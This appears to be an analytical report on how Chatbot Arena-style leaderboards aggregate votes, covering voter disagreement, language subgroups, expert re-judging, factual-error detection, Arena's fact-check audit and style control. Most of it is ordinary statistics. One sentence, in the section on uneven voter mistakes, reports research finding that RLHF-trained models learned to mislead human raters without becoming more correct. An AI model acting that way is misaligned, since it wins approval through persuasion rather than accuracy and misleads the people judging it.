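Suppose model A wins 60% of its battles with model B, which gives it a lead of about 70 Elo points. Every user might choose A about 60% of the time, because A's answers are usually better but not always. Or 60% of users might always choose A while the other 40% always choose B. A ranking with A on top suits everyone in the first case but is wrong for 40% of users in the second. If each user votes only once, the votes look the same in both cases.

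To distinguish real disagreement among voters, which statisticians call heterogeneity, from chance, researchers need either some information about the voters or several votes from each one. Otherwise they can mistake chance for disagreement or miss disagreement that exists.

### Do languages have rankings of their own?

Moondra, Lanka and colleagues argue in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) that Arena's users disagree too much for a single ranking to describe them. They used a public set of Arena votes from 2025, with 89,193 decisive votes and 19,375 ties on 52 models in 116 languages. They fitted a global ranking and 388 separate rankings for particular languages, language families, tasks and combinations of these, leaving out any group with fewer than 50 votes.

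When models were ranked separately within language groups, the gap between the highest and lowest scores was about a hundred times as wide as in the global ranking. Grok 4 ranked third globally but last in the Afro-Asiatic family, which includes Arabic and Hausa. A set of five rankings "covered" over 96% of all votes, compared with 21% for the global ranking. Moondra and colleagues conclude that the apparent noise in the votes comes from combining groups that agree internally but conflict with one another.

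Several of their figures are weaker evidence than they look. They say the top 50 models on Arena's site were within 50 points of each other in May 2026, and they give the leader a 53% chance of beating the 50th. A 50-point lead on Arena's scale means a 57% chance; they got 53% by using natural logarithms on a base-10 scale. In their own data, the 1st and 50th models were 268 points apart, which gives the leader an 82% chance. Even small gaps wouldn't show that voters disagree, since the best 50 of several hundred models may be about equally good.

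They also report that 72% of decisive votes "cancel", meaning that a vote for A over B offsets a vote for B over A. If A wins a share $p$ of its battles with B, and $p$ is more than half, then a share $2(1-p)$ of the votes cancel. A 100-point lead means a 64% win rate, so 72% of the votes cancel. This would happen even if all users had identical tastes and A wrote the better answer 64% of the time.

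Small groups produce extreme scores, which is also a simpler explanation for the wide spreads within language groups. With 50 votes and 52 models, the average model has about two battles, and the fit must estimate 51 score differences from only 50 votes. A model that wins both its battles has no finite best-fitting score. Even 1,000 votes on 52 equally good models would typically produce a spread of about 250 points, close to the global ranking's 277. A spread a hundred times the global one would imply odds of about 10<sup>69</sup> to 1 between the best and worst models, which no group of voters could have demonstrated.

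Moondra and colleagues compared the language groups with random groups of votes, which had much narrower spreads. This would rule out small group size as the reason for the language groups' wider spreads if each random group were as small as the language group it was compared with, but they don't give the random groups' sizes. They also scored each group's ranking on the same votes they had used to fit it.

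The result for the five rankings depends on the definition of coverage. A ranking covers a vote if it gave the winner at least a certain chance, apparently 65%. If model A wins 64% of its battles with model B, a ranking that correctly predicts 64% covers none of those votes, while one that wrongly predicts 99% covers 64% of them. A set of rankings covers a vote if any ranking in it does. If each of five rankings confidently predicted winners chosen by separate coin tosses, the set would cover 1 − 0.5<sup>5</sup>, or about 97%, of the votes.

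The rankings the program selected make this explanation more likely. At the 65% threshold, one version of the set contained rankings for Thai, Dutch creativity questions, Japanese maths, Arabic code and Romanian questions needing specialist knowledge. None was for English, the most common language on the platform. At 95%, the set of seven included a ranking for Latin.

Grok 4's last place may also be largely due to chance. The model came out on July 9, 2025, less than two weeks before the newest model in the data, so it probably had few Arabic battles. In some groups, no chain of battles connects all the models. Among Italian creative-writing questions, Llama 4 Maverick beat GPT-4.1 mini, and o3 beat an Amazon Nova model. The fit ranked all four models even though there were no battles between the two pairs.

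Language probably does affect which model people prefer, since a model can be good at English and poor at Hungarian. One could test this fairly by fitting a ranking to half of the Hungarian votes and checking whether it predicts the other half better than the global ranking does. That would not show whether Hungarian speakers agree with one another. As Moondra and colleagues acknowledge, the data don't identify voters, so nobody can separate differences between users from inconsistency in one user's votes.

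### Why a mild majority can beat a strong minority

Votes also leave out how strongly people feel, which is why a mild majority could outvote a strong minority in the earlier example. To study this, researchers give each user a utility for each model, a number from 0 to 1 for how much the user gets out of its answers. The user then chooses A over B with probability

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (u_A - u_B)}}$$

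where $\beta$, the inverse temperature, sets how reliably votes follow utilities. At $\beta = 0$, people vote at random, and at high values they almost always choose the model they prefer.

Let $\beta$ be 10. Suppose 60% of users prefer A by 0.2, and 40% prefer B by 1.0. The first group votes for A 88% of the time and the second almost never does, so A wins 53% of the votes. But B's average utility is higher by 0.4 × 1.0 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.28. B's supporters care five times as much, but they can't vote for B five times as often as A's supporters vote for A, because A's supporters already do so 88% of the time.

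A model's chance of winning a vote levels off as its utility advantage grows, so vote shares lose information that no later calculation can restore. If the chance rose linearly instead, vote shares would correctly order two models by average utility. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, prove that when each user makes only one comparison, no method of counting votes can guarantee finding the model with the highest average utility, even with an unlimited number of users.

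The proof relies on a population in which every matchup is a tie. With $\beta = 10$, for example, about 4.8% of users could get a utility of 1 from one special model and 0 from every other model. The remaining 95.2% would get 0 from the special model and 0.01 from each of the others. The small group's strong preference exactly balances the large group's weak one, so every pair of models splits the votes 50 to 50. The special model has an average utility of 0.048, and the others about 0.0095. Because the votes don't reveal which model is special, anyone choosing among many models will probably pick one with about a fifth of the best model's average utility.

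In general, the unavoidable worst-case loss is a factor of

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

which is 5 at $\beta = 10$ but only 1.08 at $\beta = 1$. The problem is therefore serious only if votes follow preferences closely. The Bradley-Terry fit can do worse than this minimum. At $\beta = 10$, its worst-case factor is more than 5 and at most 25. An older voting method called maximal lotteries achieves the minimum. It picks the winner at random from a mix of models that no single model beats more than half the time.

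Gölz and colleagues apply their results to Chatbot Arena and warn that the loss could be unlimited if a platform chooses pairs unevenly, as Arena does by favouring new and highly ranked models. However, they analyse an unweighted fit, and Arena's weighting of matchups should remove much of that risk. Their results also describe worst cases, so they show limits on what votes can prove but don't estimate how wrong Arena's ranking is.

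### Asking the same person again

The 53% vote for A could also come from a population in which every user prefers A by just 0.011. Asking each user to compare the models twice would distinguish the two cases. A user's two verdicts would match 87% of the time in the divided population and 50% of the time in the uniform one.

Aiyer and Shao proved that, with the best methods, the number of repeats needed to rank models by average utility grows with the logarithm of one over the gap between the models, so halving the gap adds only a fixed number of repeats. They also proved that no method can improve on that rate. The simplest method, which estimates each user's difference in utility on a given task and then averages the estimates, does not achieve it because those estimates are biased when they rest on few votes. The number of repeats it needs grows with the square of one over the gap, so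 halving the gap quadruples the repeats.

One of their methods counts winning streaks. If a user chooses A with probability $p$, then

$$u_A - u_B = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{p^k-(1-p)^k}{k}$$

Here $p^k$ is the chance that A wins $k$ comparisons in a row, and $(1-p)^k$ is the chance that B does. Researchers can therefore count how often each model wins once, twice in a row and so on, and add up the results across users, without needing an accurate estimate of any one user's $p$. Stopping after a fixed number of repeats leaves out longer streaks, but the error shrinks exponentially as that number rises.

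The method also needs only a few answers from most users, because it draws the number of repeats at random for each user and task. It gives extra weight to the long streaks of the few who answer more. The average number of repeats then stays constant however small the gap is, and was between 1 and 2.24 in Aiyer and Shao's simulations.

But that constant and the number of repeats required in the worst case both depend on $\beta$. Under the lower bound, each extra repeat cuts the unavoidable error by about 75% when $\beta$ is 1, but by only about 1% when $\beta$ is 10. Strong preferences are the hardest to measure, because someone who chooses B ten times out of ten might prefer it strongly or very strongly.

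Aiyer and Shao take no position on whether average utility is the right goal. That goal requires treating one person's 0.2 as comparable to another's, and it lets a minority with strong preferences outweigh a majority. A company choosing one assistant for its staff might reasonably prefer the model that most of them like.

### Who votes

Arena's voters are self-selected, since anyone can visit the site. The public votes used by Moondra and colleagues record the time and language of each battle but nothing else about the voter. Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) describes such platforms as drawing mostly tech enthusiasts, which fits the lean towards software developers that Singh and colleagues reported. Neither description comes with a survey of voters.

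Rival platforms collect more information about their users, but those users are also unusual. Showdown takes its votes from contributors to Outlier, a platform run by Scale AI, who come from over 100 countries and 70 languages. Scale says it can verify each contributor's country, age, language, education and profession, and it publishes separate rankings for such groups. According to Bloomberg, voting is voluntary and unpaid, and contributors get free access to expensive models in return. Even with so many countries represented, people who join a data-labelling company's network aren't typical of the public.

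In November 2025, a platform run by the French government opened a leaderboard that ranks models by the preferences of French-language users (*compar:IA*, 2026). The ranking combines votes on whole conversations with reactions to single messages. Its developers warn that the results depend on who chooses to take part and what they ask, and call the ranking "indicative rather than definitive".

### Rankings from sampled populations

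Researchers can control who takes part by recruiting voters instead of waiting for them to arrive. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) contains ratings from 1,500 English-speaking participants from many countries, including samples that match the British and American censuses. Each rating links to a profile of the person who gave it, so researchers can compare groups and follow one person across several ratings. The researchers chose controversial and value-laden subjects, on which they expected people to disagree.

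Prolific, a company that recruits participants for online studies, ran a larger project called HUMAINE. In it, 23,404 people in Britain and the United States compared 28 models (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*). Each participant chose a topic and sent the same three or more messages to two anonymous models before voting. The task took about 15 minutes and paid £9 an hour, or roughly £2.25 a vote.

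Petrova and colleagues recruited 22 groups defined by country and by age, ethnicity or political affiliation. Each group contributed between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons. They estimated one general strength per model and added adjustments for the voter's age, ethnicity and politics, rather than fitting a separate ranking to each group. Partial pooling pulls these adjustments towards zero unless the votes clearly support them. This guards against the inflated spreads that separate rankings produce for small groups.

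They then weighted the groups to match census figures. Suppose a model leads by 30 points among people under 35 and trails by 10 among everyone else. If half of the participants are under 35, its average lead is 10 points. If under-35s make up 30% of the population, weighting reduces the lead to 2 points.

Age divided the voters most. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for politics and 1.3 for ethnicity. Chance is unlikely to explain why the difference was about twice as large for age, since the groups were of similar size. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked 1st among Americans aged 18 to 34 and 5th among those over 55. In Britain, it ranked 2nd and 10th in the same age groups. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with older voters and came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best model in the study.

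The difference between HUMAINE and Arena is larger than any of these. Magistral Medium was in the group just below the top two in HUMAINE's ranking of 28 models. In Moondra and colleagues' global ranking based on Arena votes, the same version was last of 52, 277 points behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, which led both lists. DeepSeek-V3-0324 was second in HUMAINE but outside Arena's top 15.

Demographics alone probably can't explain gaps like these. HUMAINE's participants mostly wanted information, often about health, sport or cooking, and only 2.4% of their conversations were about technical help, while about a quarter of Arena's questions in mid-2025 involved coding. HUMAINE also required longer conversations and ran the models through a different service. Separating these causes would require showing both groups of voters the same questions and answers.

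Census weighting also corrects only for the traits it includes. A 60-year-old who takes paid online surveys may use chatbots differently from other 60-year-olds. HUMAINE therefore doesn't show what the British or American public prefers, but it is better evidence on that question than a ranking whose voters' ages are unknown.

### A ranking for each question

Splitting votes into ever smaller groups soon becomes impractical. Requests for help with SQL, a language for querying databases, made up 0.6% of Arena's questions in early 2025. In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) estimated that a stable SQL ranking would need 3,000 to 5,000 votes on such questions, which would mean collecting around a million votes in total.

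"Prompt-to-Leaderboard" trains a language model to read a question and predict how every competing model would rank on it. The method takes an existing model and replaces the part that chooses the next word with one that outputs a Bradley-Terry strength for each competitor. It then trains the model on up to 1.5 million Arena votes so that the predicted strengths match the results. Because the model learns from similar questions, it can rank the competitors on a question nobody has asked before.

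Frick and colleagues tested the predictions on 41,507 votes that they had held back from training. The single overall ranking predicted these votes better than random guessing did, and the rankings for individual questions improved on the overall ranking by several times that margin. The study of languages lacked this kind of test. The results show that which model people prefer depends on the question. For example, the predicted rankings put OpenAI's o1-mini well ahead of GPT-4o on arithmetic and well behind it on writing a suspenseful horror story.

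Averaging the predictions over one person's past questions can also show which model suits that person's work. For Chinese and maths questions, 100 to 250 examples were enough to come close to the ranking from thousands of votes. But the program's only input is the question, so two people who ask the same questions get the same ranking, even if one likes short answers and the other likes long ones.

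In January 2025, the team entered a router on Chatbot Arena. It sent each question to whichever of 34 models had the highest predicted score. The best version scored 1389 and took first place, 25 points ahead of the strongest single model, Gemini-Exp-1206. Its lowest score in any category was 51 points above the highest such score among the single models.

A 25-point lead means winning 53.6% of battles. A program that switched models for each question would therefore have beaten the overall leader only slightly more than half the time, even though preferences vary a lot from one question to the next. Better predictions might widen that lead, but the overall ranking was already a good guide for many users.

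### The case for one overall list

Many decisions require one model for many people, such as when a company buys an assistant for all its staff or a developer chooses a default model for an app. Whoever decides has to average over those people's different preferences. In an overall ranking, this averaging is explicit and based on far more votes than any subgroup has.

Many separate rankings would also make it easier for developers to advertise whichever one places their model highest. If 52 equally good models each had the same chance of coming first in each of 389 rankings, each model would come first in seven or eight of them on average.

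A single ranking can include a minority's favorite models near the top, even if the majority dislikes them. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 60% of users rank six models from A (best) to F (worst) and the other 40% rank them in reverse. The Bradley-Terry ranking matches the majority's, so its top three models are A, B and C, which the minority considers the three worst. Moving F into the top three would give each group a model it likes.

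Haghtalab and colleagues use this idea to propose a rule that no more than about $1/k$ of users should prefer some excluded model to every model in a top-$k$ list. In simulations based on Arena votes for 20 models, the Bradley-Terry order broke this rule for the top four and top five when users within each question category had similar tastes, but never when their tastes varied widely. The order from the researchers' own method always satisfied the rule.

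Their method would be hard to use on Arena today. Each user's next comparison has to depend on their previous answers, and the number of comparisons per user grows with the length of the list, whereas Arena's early voters cast fewer than three votes each. The mathematical guarantee is also loose. Depending on the settings, it allows at least $64/k$ of users to be dissatisfied instead of $1/k$. For a top ten, that limit is above 100% of users, so it restricts nothing. The simulated results were much better than the guarantee.

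Other researchers propose replacing the single ranking with a group of winners or letting readers build their own rankings. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) select a set of models that should still perform well if the mix of voters or tasks changes. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) presents an interface where readers choose which kinds of question to include and how much each counts.

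These tools can supplement an overall list. Next to each model's rank spread, Arena could add a column showing how much the model's score changes between languages. Partial pooling would help keep a few dozen votes in Latin from looking like a distinct set of preferences.

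## How often does the better answer win the vote?

When specialists re-judge battles, they agree with the original voter about 73% to 89% of the time. Agreement tends to be highest when voters can see or test the result, as with an animation or a working program. People are much worse at noticing a false statement in a well-written answer. How much their mistakes harm a ranking depends on whether they affect all models equally.

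### What a vote leaves out

A vote records which of two answers one person preferred, but not whether that answer was correct, how much better it was, or whether it was any good.

Suppose model A answers 30% of a set of hard questions correctly and each of its rivals answers 20% correctly, with each model's results independent of the others'. Voters always recognize a correct answer, and call a tie when both answers are right or both are wrong. If a tie counts as half a win, A scores 55% against each rival, which gives it an Elo lead of 35 points. A model that gets 70% of the questions wrong can therefore lead its rivals by about the distance between first and fifteenth place on Arena's text leaderboard in November 2026.

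"Both are bad" votes could reveal such failures, but the fit counts them as ties. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that never changed. On average, 17.1% of the votes were "both are bad", and that share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for the same pair of models. It also rose among votes from the same person. In 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat, so people had become harder to please without changing their minds about which model was better.

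Meanwhile, the models improved. Chen and colleagues estimate that an average model from August 2024 would score 78% against one from May 2023, a lead of about 220 points. But voters chose "both are bad" in 19.4% of all votes at the start and 20.6% at the end. Neither figure measures how good the answers were in absolute terms, because the score only compares models with each other and the "both are bad" share depends on the voters' standard, which kept rising.

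Counting "both are bad" votes as ties also narrows the gap between two models' scores. If the stronger model wins 64% of decisive votes and there are no other ties, its lead falls from 84 points to 76 when "both are bad" votes rise from 15.5% to 23.3% of the total. Chen and colleagues found a rise of that size in the fourteen pairs of models that were often compared in both years.

### Experts and voters on the same battles

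For its 2024 paper, LMSYS had graduate students re-judge 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and two weaker models without seeing the models' names. Researchers have since run similar checks on other platforms. For *BigCodeArena* (2025), which compares models on programming, two experienced programmers ran the code from 470 sessions. For *Can Large Models Fool the Eye?* (2025), two language-model researchers re-judged 150 battles between animations of moving figures.

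If two experts disagree about a battle, no voter can agree with both. The last column shows the highest average rate of agreement with the experts that voters could therefore reach.

| Battles | Voter agrees with expert | Experts agree with each other | Ceiling for voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2-13B | 73% and 78% | 90% | 95% |
| GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo | 74% and 83% | 79% | 90% |
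| Programs | 80% and 86% | 83% | 92% |
| Animations | 84% to 89% | 95% to 96% | 97% to 98% |

When judging programs, voters agreed with the experts about as often as the experts agreed with each other. In the older text battles, voters agreed with experts less often than experts agreed with each other, at least in battles against Llama-2-13B. LMSYS attributed most of that gap to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors, and the disagreement between experts mainly to questions with no single right answer.

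The LMSYS figures are weaker support for votes than they seem, because GPT-4-Turbo was much better than its opponents. The experts preferred it in 82% to 89% of battles. Ties aside, someone who voted for it every time without reading the answers would have matched the experts more often than the real voters did. The figures show that voters and experts favour the same model when the difference is large, but not how well voters can separate two close ones.

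Experts disagree more when the answers are long or the criteria are loose. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts judge each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.50 on law and regulation and 0.35 on the arts.

Individual disagreements can cancel out in a ranking. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) used 10,461 comparisons that two paid crowdworkers and two experts had each judged. When the crowdworkers agreed with each other and the experts agreed with each other, the two groups picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Both groups still ranked the six models in the same order.

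Jha warns against taking much comfort from that. Switching from experts to crowdworkers typically moved a model's win rate by 1.9 percentage points, which is about 13 points on Arena's scale for evenly matched models. Most of the six models were too far apart for a shift of that size to change their order. With ten models spread over the same range, Jha estimates an 86% chance that at least one would change rank, and with twenty it is nearly certain. Arena's top fifteen models are even closer together.

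### Surge AI's review of 500 votes

The least favorable figure comes from Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluation. In a December 2025 post, it reported disagreeing with 52% of the 500 Arena votes it reviewed. It argued that voters skim for two seconds and reward length, formatting and confidence.

In one of its examples, about a line Dorothy speaks in *The Wizard of Oz*, the winning answer placed the line at her first sight of the Emerald City, while the losing answer correctly placed it at her arrival in Oz. In another, the winning answer was that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The rectangular pan is nearly twice as large, with an area of 117 square inches compared with about 64, so a cook who swapped the pans would have far too much batter or far too little.

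These examples show that clearly wrong answers can win, but not how often they do. Surge AI did not publish details of its method, such as how it chose the votes, who reviewed them or how it counted ties. It also has a commercial interest in the result. Microsoft has used Surge AI's raters to compare models in blind tests, and Surge AI now runs a rival leaderboard graded by its own experts.

The 52% disagreement is also hard to interpret without knowing how often two careful reviewers would disagree with each other. In LMSYS's check, the experts disagreed on 10% to 21% of battles. The experts who judged research reports disagreed on 29%, and the two experts in Jha's data disagreed on 50.1%, though they could also call a tie. If Surge AI's reviewers had to name a winner every time, random guessing would produce about the same disagreement as they found. That would mean Arena's votes contained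 no information, which doesn't fit the other evidence. If a quarter of all verdicts were ties, guessing would produce about 65% disagreement, so the agreement between the reviewers and Arena's votes would be poor but better than chance.

Surge AI gives no timings to support its claim about two-second votes, and voters in at least one arena were paying some attention. During a four-day event at a language-model conference and online, *RSI Arena* (2026) included battles with one off-topic answer as checks, and voters passed 100 of 102. But conference visitors are probably more careful than most people, and an off-topic answer is much easier to spot than a misplaced line from a film.

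### Do people notice factual errors?

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* that raters who seem careful can still miss factual errors. Their crowdworkers rated off-topic answers below the alternative more than 97% of the time. But when one group rated answers from 1 to 5 and another group marked the errors in them, factual errors lowered the ratings much less than refusals to answer did.

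The crowdworkers also overlooked many errors when asked to look for them. The researchers checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error and found more factual mistakes than the crowdworkers had, especially in answers written in an assertive tone. The crowdworkers even marked off-topic answers as less factual, although an off-topic answer can still be true. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a general impression first and then judge the details to match. The models they tested are long outdated, but people have probably not become much better at checking facts since.

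A wrong answer can even be more convincing than a right one. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which, when a model gave no explanation or sources, people agreed with its wrong answers 78.2% of the time and its right ones 67.2% of the time. They were also more confident after reading the wrong ones. The researchers had deliberately picked questions that most people get wrong, and they caution that the result probably doesn't apply to questions in general. On Arena, the effect would matter for questions where a popular misconception makes a wrong answer tempting.

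Experience with an unreliable assistant only partly teaches people to distrust it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people learned after each question whether the assistant had been right. An assistant that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded them 61% of the time. Arena's voters have less to learn from, because the models are anonymous and nobody tells them which answer was correct.

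Seeing two answers may help protect voters from trusting a wrong one. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) asked people to judge a model's answers, half of which were wrong. Explanations and written-out reasoning led them to accept more answers as correct. Misplaced trust was least common when people saw arguments both for and against an answer. Two answers that contradict each other could have a similar effect by alerting the voter that at least one is wrong, but the voter gets no such warning if both contain the same error.

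*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) reports a small test of whether people prefer the more correct conversation. Annotators compared 96 pairs of conversations with the source material in front of them and rated 39 pairs equally good. In the other 57 pairs, they preferred the conversation with the higher correctness score 41 times, or 72%. This figure is approximate because the 95% interval runs from 59% to 82% and a language model assigned the correctness scores.

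### Even and uneven mistakes

Suppose model A gives the better answer in a share $s$ of its battles with B, and voters choose the better answer with probability $q$, whichever model wrote it. A's share of the votes is then

$$\frac{1}{2} + (2q-1)\left(s-\frac{1}{2}\right)$$

Like random votes, such mistakes shrink the better model's lead but don't reverse it, as long as $q$ is above one half. If A is better in 64% of battles and voters are right 80% of the time, A wins 58.4% of the votes, and its lead shrinks from 100 points to 59. At that accuracy, a small gap can still be detected, but reaching the same certainty takes about 2.8 times as many votes as it would with perfect voters.

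The two matchups in LMSYS's check are consistent with this kind of shrinkage. GPT-4-Turbo's lead over Llama-2-13B was about 254 points based on the voters' choices, and 329 and 370 points based on the two experts' choices. Its lead over GPT-3.5-Turbo was 203 points based on the voters' choices, and 269 and 370 based on the experts'.

Mistakes that favour one model are more damaging, even when there are fewer of them. Let A give the better answer in 55% of battles, and let B write more persuasively when it is wrong:

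| Voters' mistakes | Share of votes that are wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | A leads by 35 points |
| Equally common whichever model is better | 40% | A leads by 7 points |
| 20% when A is better, 5% when B is better | 13% | B leads by 26 points |

An agreement rate therefore can't show whether a ranking is sound. Voters who are right 60% of the time could produce the correct order even when voters who are right 87% of the time don't.

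Training models to win human approval may also lead voters to make mistakes that favor some models over others. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found in experiments that such training made people approve of a model's answers more often without making the answers more correct.

### Arena's own fact-check

In July 2026, Arena published an audit of more than 2 million factual claims from its battles. Search programs checked each claim against the web and estimated the probability that it was true. About 87% of the claims in text battles were true. Models made an average of five claims per answer. If errors were independent, about half of the answers with five claims would contain a false claim. Errors probably cluster in some answers, which would make that share lower.

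Arena found only a weak positive correlation between models' vote scores and their factual accuracy scores, and described the two as "largely orthogonal". Vote scores had risen over time for nearly all developers, but only OpenAI's main models had also become steadily more accurate. Google's most accurate models were still the Gemini 2.5 series from 2025.

Arena now offers an optional ranking that combines the two. In each battle with checkable claims, the model whose claims are more likely to be true on average gets the larger share of a second, factual result. The fit then looks for the scores that minimise

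$$(1-w)\,L_{\text{votes}} + w\,L_{\text{facts}}$$

where each $L$ measures how badly the scores fit one set of results and $w$ is the weight on facts, 25% by default. A model that makes no claims gets a tie if its opponent's claims are true and a win if they are false. The votes are there to stop a model from rising simply by refusing to say anything.

As $w$ increases, OpenAI's GPT and SpaceXAI's Grok models rise or stay level, while Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models fall or stay level. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fall sharply. One would expect these shifts if voters' failure to check facts helps some models more than others, although the votes also reflect qualities unrelated to facts.

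The fact-check averages all claims equally, so an answer with nine trivial true claims and one dangerous error scores 90%, while one with four true claims and one harmless error scores 80%. The search programs can also be wrong. Arena adjusts their probabilities using claims with verified labels, which should correct general overconfidence but not every individual mistake.

### Comparison with tests that have answer keys

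If votes had little to do with ability, Arena's order would differ widely from the order on tests with known answers. *LivingArena* (2026) lists scores for the same six models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, and on Arena's leaderboard of June 10, 2026:

| Model | MMLU-Pro | Arena score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.2 | 1474 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 93.8 | 1492 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.4 | 1498 |
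| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Preview | 91.5 | 1457 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.7 | 1471 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview | 85.2 | 1434 |

The rank correlation between Arena and MMLU-Pro across the six models is 0.71. This is about as high as the correlation between two ordinary tests with answer keys, for which Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* gives a median of 0.73 across 17 tests. But six models are very few, and random orders would produce a correlation this high about one time in fifteen.

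*Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) found a similar link in a much larger set of Arena votes from 2024 and 2025. Voters tended to prefer models with higher scores on knowledge tests, whatever the request. Higher scores on coding tests went with more votes on maths and coding requests but fewer on writing, casual conversation and requests for information, a difference that a single correlation across all tasks would not show.

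The link with knowledge tests is compatible with Arena's weak correlation for facts. A multiple-choice test measures whether a model can pick the right answer, while Arena's audit measures how much of what a model says is true. A model that does well on the test can still score lower on the audit by adding details that may be wrong.

### Questions that voters can't judge

The person who asked a question is often the best judge of whether an answer is useful. Someone who asks for a funny scene with a lamia knows whether the scene is funny, and an expert's disagreement doesn't make them wrong. Users lose this advantage when they ask about something they don't know.

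*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) gives code as an example. People who don't understand a programming language may have to judge a program by its style. Running the program gives them better evidence, which may be why voters did so well on BigCodeArena. Legal arguments and summaries of medical research have no equivalent test, and checking one citation can take longer than reading both answers. Arena's audit found that claims were least accurate in law and government, where few voters are likely to have training.

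Arena now argues that models have become better than humans at checking facts, and that users increasingly ask about subjects outside their own knowledge. Both trends make users' votes a weaker test of correctness.

Mistakes on such questions can change the order of models even if they favour no particular model. Suppose half the battles between A and B are on expert questions, where A gives the better answer 70% of the time, and half are on everyday questions, where B gives the better answer 60% of the time. Voters who always chose the better answer would put A ahead by 35 points. If voters judge everyday questions perfectly but can only guess on expert ones, B leads by 35 points, because their votes no longer reflect A's advantage on expert questions. The two models tie when voters are right on 75% of the expert questions.

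## How far do length, formatting and tone decide votes?

In August 2024, GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, shared sixth place on Chatbot Arena with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though many users thought Claude was clearly better. When LMSYS adjusted the scores for answer length and formatting, GPT-4o mini fell to 11th and Claude rose to 4th. People who can't check an answer's facts can still see that it is long, neatly laid out and friendly. Answers with these features tend to win more votes, but it is much less clear how much of that advantage is undeserved.

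### Comparing models at equal style

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced the adjustment, called style control. It adds four terms to the Bradley-Terry model, for differences in length, headings, lists and bold text:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4)}}$$

Each $z$ is the difference between the two answers in one feature, and each $\gamma$ is that feature's weight. The fit estimates the weights and the models' strengths together from the same votes. When two answers have the same style, every $z$ is zero and the prediction depends only on the models' strengths, so a model's adjusted score is its estimated strength at equal style.

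The differences are relative. If $f_i$ and $f_j$ are the lengths of the two answers, $z$ is based on

$$\frac{f_i - f_j}{f_i + f_j}$$

Answers of 520 and 500 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) differ by only 0.02 on this measure, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33. LMSYS then put the four features on a common scale and found these weights:

| Feature | All four features | Formatting only | Length only |
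|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | | 0.267 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | |
| Headings | 0.024 | 0.044 | |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.056 | |

Length had by far the largest effect. Formatting gets more weight in a fit that omits length, probably because long answers tend to contain more lists and headings.

If one unit on the common scale is a standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one unit longer than its rival gains an advantage equivalent to 43 rating points. Suppose model A wins 60% of its battles against model B, which corresponds to a 70-point lead, and A's answers are typically one unit longer. Style control attributes 43 of those points to length, which leaves A with a 27-point lead and a 54% chance of winning when the answers are equally long.

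The adjustment moved some well-known models a long way:

| Model | Original rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

A version of GPT-4o used in ChatGPT stayed first throughout. On hard questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to tie with it, and GPT-4o mini fell from 4th to 11th.

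### The default list and the test of tone

By August 2025, Arena applied style control by default, but that month it made an exception for its new search leaderboard because style affected votes differently there. Arena still publishes the text, image-question, search and document leaderboards both with and without the adjustment. Scale AI's Showdown has its own style control, described in the *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025).

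In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, extended Arena's method to emojis and tone. They used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort each model's answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time, perhaps because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun.

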